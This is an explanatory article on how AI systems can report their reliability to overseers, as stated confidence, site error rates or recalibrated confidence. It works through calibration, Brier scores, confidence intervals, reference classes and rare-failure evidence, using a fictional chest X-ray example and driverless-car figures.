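# Reporting AI reliability as past error rates at a site or as the model's own confidence

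## Two ways for an AI system to report its reliability

An AI system has two main ways to report its reliability to its overseers, the people or institutions that decide whether to act on its output. It can state its confidence, the probability it gives that its current answer is right, or it can report a track record, a count of its right and wrong outputs in past cases with known outcomes. The theory behind both comes largely from statistics and weather forecasting, and much of the practical experience comes from medicine. The choice between them has become common because language models can write a percentage next to any answer.

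Take a hospital where an AI system reads chest X-rays. It flags a pneumothorax, air in the chest that can collapse a lung, and a doctor has to decide what to do about the alarm. The system could attach any of three reports (the figures are fictional):

- "I am 92% confident."
- "Of the last 200 readings of this kind here, radiologists overturned 18."
- "When I said 90 to 95% here, I was right 41 times out of 52."

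The 92% is the model's stated confidence about this one alarm, which it can produce from the image alone. Nobody can check the figure on one patient, because a 92% chance is compatible with either outcome. Checking it requires a record of the stated confidence and what the patient turned out to have for many alarms.

The 18 in 200 is a track record, showing that 91% of past alarms stood. It applies to the present patient only so far as that patient resembles the earlier ones, so somebody has to choose which cases count as "of this kind" (the reference class). It also requires outcomes, and "overturned" is a stand-in for "wrong", since the count misses any error that no radiologist looked at again. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, consider proposals to let AI clear normal X-rays in Britain without a human reader.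 They point out that removing the reader would also end the usual discrepancy audits, and suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection. Where outcome records exist, however, the hospital holds them and can recalculate the rate without asking the vendor.

The 41 in 52, or 79%, is recalibrated confidence, which replaces the system's stated figure with how often it was right when it gave that figure before. Calculating it requires a log of both confidence and outcomes, which hospitals may not have. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested a product called hChestXR on 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. They had its yes-or-no outputs but not the underlying scores, so they could count false alarms but not sort them by confidence. At another Turkish hospital, the same product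 scored each finding from 1 to 100, but Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, could not access scores of 50 or below, and they also left calibration out of their analysis.

The 79% is evidence that the 92% and the 91% don't confirm each other, although a doctor who saw only those two figures would think they did. If the 52 alarms are among the 200, the other 148 contain only 7 errors, so they were right 95% of the time. If the system usually gives figures like 98%, then 92% is low for this system, and the doctor should treat this alarm as one of the weaker ones.

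### Where a model's probability comes from

An image classifier produces a number for each finding, and the software raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. That number is not necessarily a probability. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes the output of Lunit INSIGHT CXR, another commercial chest X-ray tool, as a "probability or abnormality score" between 0 and 100. A score can rank images well without matching how often the finding is actually present. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* uses the example of lymphoma in dogs, where a reader might take an output of 0.8 to mean an "80% chance". Checking that interpretation requires comparing outputs with known diagnoses, and the article recommends showing the raw output and the calibrated figure side by side. The two can differ noticeably. In *Designing for Appropriate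 Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) trained a skin-cancer classifier that was right on 12 of their 15 experimental images, or 80%. Its raw confidence on those images averaged 0.88, compared with 0.80 after recalibration.

Language models produce two different numbers that are easy to confuse. The first is token probability. A language model builds its text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. When the answer must be A, B, C or D, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) takes the probabilities of the four letters and rescales them to sum to 1. For longer answers, the token probabilities multiply. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.65, so an answer can look doubtful just because it is long, and researchers often use the geometric mean instead (here 0.87). Token probability measures how likely the model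 is to write these words next, not how likely they are to be true. A model that divides its probability between "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung" gives each a middling value, even though a doctor would treat them as the same answer.

Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer is conditional on that reasoning, as *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) notes. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) used five open models and four sets of questions, kept each answer fixed, and changed only the text before it. The answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

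The other number is stated confidence, the "92%" that the model writes out as text. It draws on an evaluation of the answer that goes beyond token probability, and the model makes that evaluation before it is asked for a rating. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the model's internal activity at the line break just after the answer explained 38%. When the researchers moved that activity from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, stated confidence fell, though the question and answer stayed the same.

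The written figure can still be inaccurate. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have well-calibrated internal information about their own accuracy, but that their stated confidence lies along a separate and nearly perpendicular direction in their internal activity. The written percentage can therefore omit a usable warning that is present in the model's internals.

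Neither number seems to be better calibrated in general. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing only the preceding text reversed which one was better calibrated in 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that, on one multiple-choice test, the two were about equally well calibrated in English, but stated confidence was clearly worse in African languages. Overseers often can't choose between the two because token probabilities are unavailable. Hsiao's *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google's Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations.

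### How to grade a probability

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The 52 alarms given 90 to 95% confidence were not well calibrated, since 79% of them were right. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, not a single case, and can be of little use by itself. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) give the example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. They also looked through the public documentation of nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

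The constant 0.7 lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate cases that turn out differently. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose that in the fictional hospital the 52 alarms all carried 92% and the other 148 all carried 98%. The higher score went to 141 of the 182 correct alarms and 7 of the 18 false ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. Subtracting ten points from every score would change the calibration but not the AUROC.

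Positive predictive value is the share of a tool's alarms that turn out to be correct, here 182 out of 200, or 91%. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the study by Basar and colleagues, hChestXR detected 19 of 21 pneumothoraces and raised no alarm for 98% of the patients without one. Its positive predictive value was still only 48%, because the other 2% of those 919 patients produced 21 false alarms. Damar and Yaman report a sensitivity and specificity for the same product that imply about 59 true alarms and 2 false ones, or a positive predictive value near 97%. Pneumothorax was three times as common among their patients. The counting rules also differed (Basar and colleagues required the software to mark the right spot), so differences between the hospitals do not explain the whole gap.

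The Brier score grades the probabilities directly. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and lower is better. A 92% alarm costs 0.0064 if it proves right and 0.8464 if it proves wrong. The score rewards honesty, and one line of algebra shows why. Let p be the true chance of being right and q the figure reported. The expected penalty is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = (q−p)² + p(1−p).

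The last term does not contain q, so the penalty is smallest when q = p. With a true chance of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.25 for reporting 0.9. Other penalties that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the gap itself instead of its square, the average would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting full certainty, so a forecaster could lower its penalty by exaggerating. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines a scoring rule as proper when a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting its actual belief. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces such rules to meteorology. Proper rules remove the reward for misreporting, but they do not make the belief well informed, and they influence a model only if somebody trains or selects it by such a score.

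The same algebra, applied separately to each group of cases with the same stated figure, splits the Brier score into parts; *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation. In the terms of Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, the score equals miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. Here are the three reports, applied to all 200 fictional alarms:

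| Report | Figures given | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site track record | 91% for every alarm | 0.082 | 0.50 |
| Stated confidence | 92% or 98% | 0.082 | 0.69 |
| Recalibrated confidence | 79% or 95% | 0.077 | 0.69 |

Stated confidence loses about 0.005 to miscalibration and earns about 0.005 through discrimination, which leaves it level with a flat 91%. Recalibration keeps the gain and removes the loss. (The table flatters it somewhat, since the 79% and 95% come from the very alarms on which they are graded.)

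Recalibration can also make predictions worse. Resin re-examined a method that sorts a classifier's scores into bins and replaces each score with the frequency observed in its bin. On a standard set of images in 100 categories, one version cut measured miscalibration by more than 90%, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3% and the Brier score more than doubled.

Brier scores from different sites also need to be compared with care. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that a system that always reports the base rate q as its confidence gets a score of q(1−q). That is 0.25 where the system is right half the time and about 0.02 where it is right 98% of the time, even though its confidence has no discrimination at either site, meaning it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A low score doesn't prove good calibration either, and *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*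 (2025) lists the belief that it does among the common misconceptions. For medical tools, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting calibration and discrimination separately, along with a measure of whether the tool leads to better decisions.

### What the dispute is about

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which reduces a situation to a few features and then turns those features into a number. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. On Höltgen's reading, they described her as a woman with a particular gene mutation and looked up the frequency for such women. A weather model works similarly, but with more features and a more complicated look-up. On this view, an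 AI system's stated confidence and a probability based on its track record both come from prediction methods, so treating one as opinion and the other as fact is misleading.

A calibrated confidence of 92% is a claim about frequency, because it means that about 92 of 100 alarms with that figure will be right. The site's flat 91% is also a probability. It is perfectly calibrated over those 200 alarms, since it gives the correct total of 182, but it doesn't distinguish the right alarms from the wrong ones. Recalibrated confidence is a track record sorted by stated confidence. Cao and colleagues relied on this link when they showed some participants a sentence about what the classifier would get right "in 100 samples like this". They could write that sentence from the recalibrated score, but had no version for the raw score because it did not match any frequency.

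The disagreement is therefore about three narrower matters. The first is who computes the figure. A model produces its own 92%, whereas a hospital, a vendor or an auditor can count overturned readings, and overseers may have reason to trust one of these more than another. The second is which cases the figure is based on. Stated confidence reflects the model's training, perhaps on data from hospitals with other machines and other patients, while the site record reflects this hospital but may be short or out of date. The third is how finely the figure distinguishes between cases. A stated probability can respond to anything visible in the image, but an unsorted site record gives the same figure for a blurred film and a textbook one. Sorting the record by confidence recovers some of the difference, but the figure then rests on 52 alarms instead of 200. Sorting it again by age and by X-ray machine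 would leave only a handful of alarms in each group, too few to check much.

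## What a past error rate can and cannot establish

A hospital that finds 3 errors in 40 readings has an observed error rate of 7.5%. The underlying rate, the share the system would get wrong over a very long run of similar cases, could be much lower or higher, because chance can strongly affect the error count in a sample this small. A confidence interval is a range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. For 3 errors in 40, the exact 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 20%.

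Both ends of the interval come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of errors in 40 independent cases. A system with an underlying rate of 20.4% would make 3 or fewer errors only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 1.6% would make 3 or more only 2.5% of the time. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. With ten times as many cases and the same 7.5% error rate (30 errors in 400 readings), the interval is still about 5% to 10.5%, only about three and a half times narrower.

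The fictional hospital described earlier had 18 errors in 200 alarms, which gives an interval of roughly 5% to 14% for the true error rate. The 52 alarms with a stated confidence of 90 to 95% included 11 errors, which gives an interval of about 11% to 35%. A confidence of 92% implies an error rate of 8%, which is below that interval. The 52 alarms are therefore enough to show that the system was overconfident about them, but too few to distinguish a true error rate of 15% from one of 30%.

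These intervals are valid only if errors occur independently. Readings of ten X-rays from the same patient, or of a week of images from a badly adjusted machine, tend to be right or wrong together, so each adds less information than an independent case would. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With clusters of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so 300 readings provide about as much information as 107 independent ones. The intervals also depend on agreement about what counts as an error, and in medicine people often disagree about that.

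### Records without errors

A record with no errors has an observed error rate of zero, but the underlying rate is probably higher. If that rate is p, the chance of n cases in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 0.05, or one in twenty, when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley and warns against calling a technique safe because nothing has gone wrong with it so far.

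After 300 cases with no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.99%. This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of being wrong is on one side. The interval for 3 errors in 40 had 2.5% on each side. By that stricter standard, the limit after 300 error-free cases is 1.22%, which does not rule out an error rate of 1%. The same arithmetic applies to a model's stated confidence. If a model states 99% confidence in each of 300 answers and all of them are right, the record is only just long enough to support that figure by the one-sided limit. Supporting 99.9% would take about 3,000 answers, all of them right.

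These limits are deliberately pessimistic, so using them as estimates causes problems. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several limits compounds the pessimism. Suppose an AI system reads images and then drafts reports, and each step has had no errors in 300 cases. Adding the two limits gives 2%, but if each step really had a 1% error rate, the chance of seeing no errors in either would be about 0.25%, far below the 5% that the rule allows for.

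In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (a distribution of error rates that seem plausible beforehand) and updates it with the error count. Priors meant to express ignorance give conflicting answers when no errors have been observed. After 10 cases without an error, a prior that treats every rate as equally likely gives an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.5/11, or 4.5%. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend putting all available information into the prior, writing that "it is better to be candid than conservative". For an AI system, much of that information is its performance in other cases, and somebody has to decide which cases are relevant.

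### Which past cases count

Suppose that the next alarm at the fictional hospital concerns a patient over 75 whose image came from a portable X-ray machine. The hospital can look up the record in several ways:

| Reference class | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 18 of 200 | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Portable machine | 9 of 45 | 20% | 10% to 35% |
| Patient over 75 | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
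| Portable machine and patient over 75 | 0 of 3 | 0% | 0% to 71% |

All four rates are correctly counted, and the patient belongs to all four classes. The last class is the most relevant, but its three cases establish almost nothing. The middle two classes have enough cases to be of some use, but one suggests that the alarm is unreliable and the other that it is reliable.

The logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked what a doctor should advise an Englishman with tuberculosis. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who gave the reference class problem its name, later recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This advice helps when one class contains another, but it does not settle the choice between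 portable machines and patients over 75, because neither class contains the other and there are no reliable statistics for their overlap.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this difficulty also affects interpretations that do not define probability as frequency, though many philosophers had thought otherwise. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still needs a reason to believe 4% rather than 20%, and if the reason is the frequency in similar cases, they still have to choose a reference class. Hájek argues that every probability is conditional, so an event has one probability given a portable machine and another given the patient's age, and the two do not contradict each other. This is an answer to what the probability of the event really is, but Hájek concedes that the question of which probability to act on remains unsolved.

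Devanesan (2023) makes a similar point about medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replying to a proposal that doctors treat probabilities for single patients as credences, or degrees of belief. Doctors who do this must still decide which objective considerations should shape the number. A model's stated confidence doesn't avoid the problem either. The model gives one figure for one patient without anyone having to pick a reference class, but that figure reflects the model's training, so the choice is already built into it, where the overseer can't see it.

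Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much such hidden choices matter. They predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant in 100 patients from Leuven, in Belgium. First they trained the same kind of model 100 times on different random samples of 10,000 synthetic cases generated from real patient data. For a typical patient, 95% of the risk estimates fell within a range of 0.04. Then they also varied the type of model, the way of measuring tumours and filling in missing values, and the hospital that supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). Across 59,400 models, the average range grew to 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1.

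The models looked equally good by the usual measures, with an average AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93 whether or not those choices varied. The range of 0.39 depends on which variants the researchers included, so it can't be assumed to apply to other diseases. The comparison between the two ranges is more informative, because larger samples shrank the first from 0.22 to 0.04 but barely reduced the second. Collecting more cases therefore solves the problem of small samples but does little about the variation that comes from choosing what to compare a patient with.

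Data can still help to make that choice. In *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed that courts treat choosing a reference class as a problem of model selection, and a University of Kent blog post raises the possibility of doing something similar in medicine. Cheng mainly discusses Akaike's information criterion, which favors a finer classification if it improves the fit to the data by more than a penalty of 1 for each extra rate estimated. Fit is measured by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted rates give to the observed outcomes. In the fictional record, separating portable machines from fixed ones raises the log-likelihood by 3.6, well above the penalty. Separating patients over 75 from the rest raises it by 1.2, barely above the penalty. The hospital should therefore sort its record by machine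 first.

When two models disagree about a group of patients, that group is also a reference class whose outcomes are worth counting. Suppose one model gives 400 patients an average risk of 10% and another gives the same patients 30%. Whatever the count, at least one model is off by ten points or more and needs correcting. Repeating this leaves fewer and fewer patients on whom well-tested models disagree. But each step takes hundreds of outcomes and corrects only group averages, so the method cannot establish the probability for one particular patient.

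### Combining a short local record with a longer one

An overseer at a new site does not have to choose between ten local cases and a large record from elsewhere. Partial pooling uses both, and gives the local record more weight as it grows. Suppose that a hospital network has an error rate of 10%, that the overseer gives this rate the weight of 50 cases, and that the new site has had 3 errors in 10. The general record counts as 5 errors in 50, and the estimate is

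(5 + 3) / (50 + 10) = 8/60, or about 13%.

The site's record alone gives an estimate of 30%, with an interval from 7% to 65%. The pooled estimate has a much narrower range, about 6% to 23%, because the overseer also assumes that this site is probably not very different from the others.

The weight of 50 expresses how strong that assumption is. In the standard model for such calculations (a beta distribution of rates across sites), an average of 10% with a weight of 50 means that the sites' true error rates have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If the standard deviation were 9 points instead, the right weight would be about 10, and the same 3 errors in 10 would give an estimate of 4/20, or 20%. A network with records from many hospitals can estimate this spread and use it to set the weight, but a vendor with records from only two can't estimate it with any precision.

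Pooling gives good estimates on average across sites but poor ones for unusual sites. If the new site's true error rate is 30%, an estimate of 13% understates it by more than half. If errors occur at the expected pace, the pooled estimate does not reach 20% until the site has 50 cases. An overseer who has a specific reason to think the site is different, such as an older machine or sicker patients, should give the other sites' data less weight from the start instead of waiting for errors to accumulate.

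Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, treat it as a truism that an operating system's reliability varies greatly from one site to another. They add that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" an environment puts on software, which would be needed to predict the failure rate at one site from the rate at another. Pooling error rates across sites avoids the need for this measurement by assuming that the new site is a random draw from the same population as the old ones, but that assumption fails if the new site differs in a known way.

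### What an average hides

A flat rate, like the fictional hospital's 91%, can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right outputs from wrong ones. For example, if a system is wrong in 2% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, its overall error rate is 16%. An overseer who is given only that figure for every case can't use it to tell which outputs are more likely to be wrong.

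The split of the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, puts a number on the loss. Sort the cases into groups by the figure reported. In a group where the report is f and the observed frequency of errors is o, the average squared gap between report and outcome is (f − o)² + o(1 − o), by the same algebra that shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. Averaging over all the groups, and writing ō for the overall frequency of errors, gives

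Brier score = average of (f − o)² − average of (o − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The three terms stand in the same order. Murphy called the first reliability, although a larger value means worse calibration, and the second resolution.

For the constant report of 16%, the first two terms are zero, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.1344. A report of 2% for easy cases and 30% for hard ones also has a first term of zero. Its resolution is 0.14² = 0.0196, because each group's rate is 14 percentage points from the average, so its Brier score is 0.1344 − 0.0196 = 0.1148.

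Even a difference as small as 0.0196 can change what an overseer does. Suppose the hospital has a human re-read every case with a reported error rate above 10%. With the constant report, staff re-read all of every 100 cases, including the 16 with errors. With the split report, they re-read only the 50 hard cases, which include 15 of the 16 errors. If the hospital can only re-read cases with a reported error rate above 20%, staff still re-read the 50 hard cases with the split report, but with the constant report they re-read none and all 16 errors get through.

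The decomposition also shows when a model that sorts cases correctly can still score worse than a constant error rate. For example, a model might separate easy cases from hard ones without mistakes but state error rates of 0% and 50% instead of the actual 2% and 30%. Its first term is 0.0202, slightly more than the 0.0196 it gains in resolution, so its Brier score of 0.1350 is worse than that of the constant 16%. Stated confidence carries this risk when it is not corrected. Recalibration would lower the model's score to 0.1148.

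Sorting cases into very small groups inflates the apparent resolution. If 100 cases all have the same true error rate of 16% and somebody divides them at random into ten groups of ten, the groups' observed rates will still differ by chance. The apparent resolution will average about 0.012, more than half the real gain from separating easy cases from hard ones. A hospital that sorts its record by ten levels of confidence should therefore check each level's error rate on new cases before relying on it.

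According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of roughly 50 million miles found that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. That reduction is an average over several cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. The average is therefore a poor guide for a regulator in Austin, no matter how many miles it covers.

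### Failures rarer than the record

Track records are least informative about failures that are both rare and severe. A system that fails dangerously once in 10,000 cases has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without such a failure. A system without this flaw would always get through them, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the flaw is absent. An overseer who initially thought there was a 50% chance of the flaw would lower that estimate only to 47.5%.

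Littlewood and Strigini worked out the consequences for software whose failure could kill many people. A common requirement for critical systems in passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. The figure isn't absurd: over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from that system. The difficulty is in showing that a system meets it. Suppose that software has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that an observer has no prior opinion about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of its running for another t hours without failure is then

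t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years of running one copy.

An observer with a strong prior opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of that conclusion then comes from the prior. In one example, a system must have an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000. An observer will be satisfied after the test only if they already believed roughly that the system met the requirement.

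Finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command-and-control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

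Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, did a similar calculation for driverless cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The formula behind the rule of three gives the number of miles without a death that would show, with 95% confidence, that a driverless fleet is no worse: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, by their formula, and therefore 8.8 billion miles. They made the same calculations for more common events:

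| Miles needed to show that… | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports Waymo's figures that its fleet has travelled 271 million miles without a driver and had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. By Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic, this is more than enough mileage to detect a 20% improvement in injuries, but just short of the minimum needed to assess deaths for a fleet that has had none. A single death would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles.

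Combining deaths with serious injuries gives more events to count. Quartz (2026) cites a figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 220 million miles, along with analysts' caution that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The counts for a single city are still small. Waymo (2026) reports a statistically significant 86% reduction in crashes with injuries in Atlanta over 5.4 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have no such crashes about 30% of the time, so even a record of zero in Atlanta would be weak evidence that the fleet has fewer of them than human drivers.

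The software engineer Derek Jones has objected that Kalra and Paddock's estimate of 400 years for the 8.8 billion miles is "just silly", because it assumes a fleet of only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking how anyone could justify allowing large numbers of autonomous cars onto the roads, and a record that depends on having large numbers of cars there comes too late for that decision. Similarly, although most types of airliner turn out to be safe, aviation regulators certifying a new type need to know whether it is one of the rare ones that will kill many passengers before somebody finds the defect.

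Jones's point does matter for AI systems that many organisations already use. A system that reads 10 million images a year builds up a long record quickly, if someone collects the errors from all the sites. But all these calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Strigini agrees with critics that this assumption is normally wrong, for instance after a software update, but defends making it because a record that is too short to support a safety claim under the most favourable assumptions is also too short under realistic ones.

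A model's stated confidence does not make up for the limits of a past error rate, because checking a stated probability of one in a million takes millions of cases to which the model assigned that probability. The stated confidence can still help people notice unusual cases.

### Evidence from outside the record

Overseers who need assurance about rare failures therefore need more evidence than a count of past cases. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends starting with an explicit claim, because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. "The system doesn't miss large pneumothoraces on adult images from a fixed machine" is a claim that tests can target, unlike "the system is safe".

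Simulation is the most direct substitute for waiting, because engineers can run thousands of rare situations in a day. However many cases they run, though, they cannot find a failure that the simulator doesn't represent. Kalra and Paddock list simulation among the methods that should supplement driving on real roads, along with accelerated testing, tests of particular scenarios and pilot studies. By 2011, when Littlewood and Strigini wrote *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. They observe that the remaining doubt is then about the test itself, such as whether the simulated inputs resemble real ones and whether the program that marks the answers is correct.

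A developer's record with similar products is also evidence of a new system's reliability. If the developer's last n systems all met their safety requirement, and an observer started with no opinion about the developer, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and in 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

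Adding a second, independently built system reduces errors less than the two systems' separate error rates suggest. If each system misses 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both will miss the same case once in 10,000. But a case that is hard for one system is often hard for the other. If all the misses occur in the hardest tenth of cases, each system misses 10% of that tenth. Even if their errors are independent within that tenth, both will miss the same case once in 1,000 cases overall. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, using two versions of software written by separate teams improved reliability, but by much less than independence would predict.

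Mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no number of test cases can do. However, it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters in the real world. Proof can also support the claim that a program has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini call the probability that this is true the program's "probability of perfection". If that probability is 90%, the chance that the program ever fails is at most 10%, however long it runs. A short record of past operation could not support that conclusion. The argument can't be used for a model already known to make errors, but it might work for a simple piece of software that limits what the model is allowed to do.

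Standards bodies disagree on how far to rely on statistics when assessing software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one standard that offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because existing methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Another, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

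Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them alone, but the improvement was modest in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis. In 2011 they wrote that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect, rejecting the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. When the evidence does not meet the requirement, they see three honest options: to use the system with limited confidence that it is safe enough, to leave it unused, or to relax the requirement openly, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

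## Computing reliability from similar past cases

A hospital that sorts its record by X-ray machine or by age is choosing a reference class by hand. An algorithm can choose one for each new case by comparing it with every past case and calculating a reliability figure from the most similar ones. Someone still has to define "similar", and the figures become less accurate when new cases stop resembling old ones.

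### Counting the nearest cases

One of the simplest of these algorithms is the Interpretable Confidence Measure (ICM), which van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues set out in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (2020). It works alongside any system that gives advice, and it has four steps:

1. Update a memory of past cases and their correct answers. The memory has a fixed size, so in the basic version each new case replaces the oldest.
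2. Select the k cases in the memory that are most similar to the present one.
3. Separate them into cases whose correct answer matches the system's present advice (supporting) and cases whose correct answer is different (opposing).
4. Compute (supporting − opposing) / k.

Suppose the fictional hospital's system has just flagged a pneumothorax and k is 20. Of the 20 most similar images in the memory, 17 showed a pneumothorax and 3 did not, so the figure is (17 − 3)/20 = 0.7. The scale runs from −1, when none of the similar cases match the advice, to 1, when all of them do. A doctor could easily misread 0.7 as a 70% chance of pneumothorax, although 85% of the similar images showed one.

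The proposed explanation for users also gives the counts. It begins "I am C(x) confident that y will be correct", where C(x) is the figure and y is the advice. It then gives the number of similar past cases and how many of them there were in which the advice "was correct" or "would be incorrect". The doctor would see 20, 17 and 3 next to the 0.7, and could work out the 85% from the counts.

More refined versions give closer cases more weight. If the three opposing images were the closest and counted fully, while the 17 supporting ones counted half, the figure would be (8.5 − 3)/11.5, or about 0.48. The figure also depends on k, the number of neighbours used. With only two neighbours, it jumps whenever one of them changes. When k is as large as the whole memory, the unweighted figure depends only on how common the advised diagnosis is in that memory. In the tests by van der Waa and colleagues,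 the best k was 10.

Those tests used two standard datasets, one of heart disease and one of handwritten digits, with three types of model for each. ICM was about as accurate as the models' own confidence scores, but the standard for accuracy was weak. ICM counted as correct if its value was zero or above when the model was right, or below zero when the model was wrong. A measure that was always positive would therefore be as accurate as the model itself, which was right 97% to 99% of the time on the digits and 74% to 78% on heart disease. The tests also did not measure calibration, since values of 0.1 and 0.9 counted the same.

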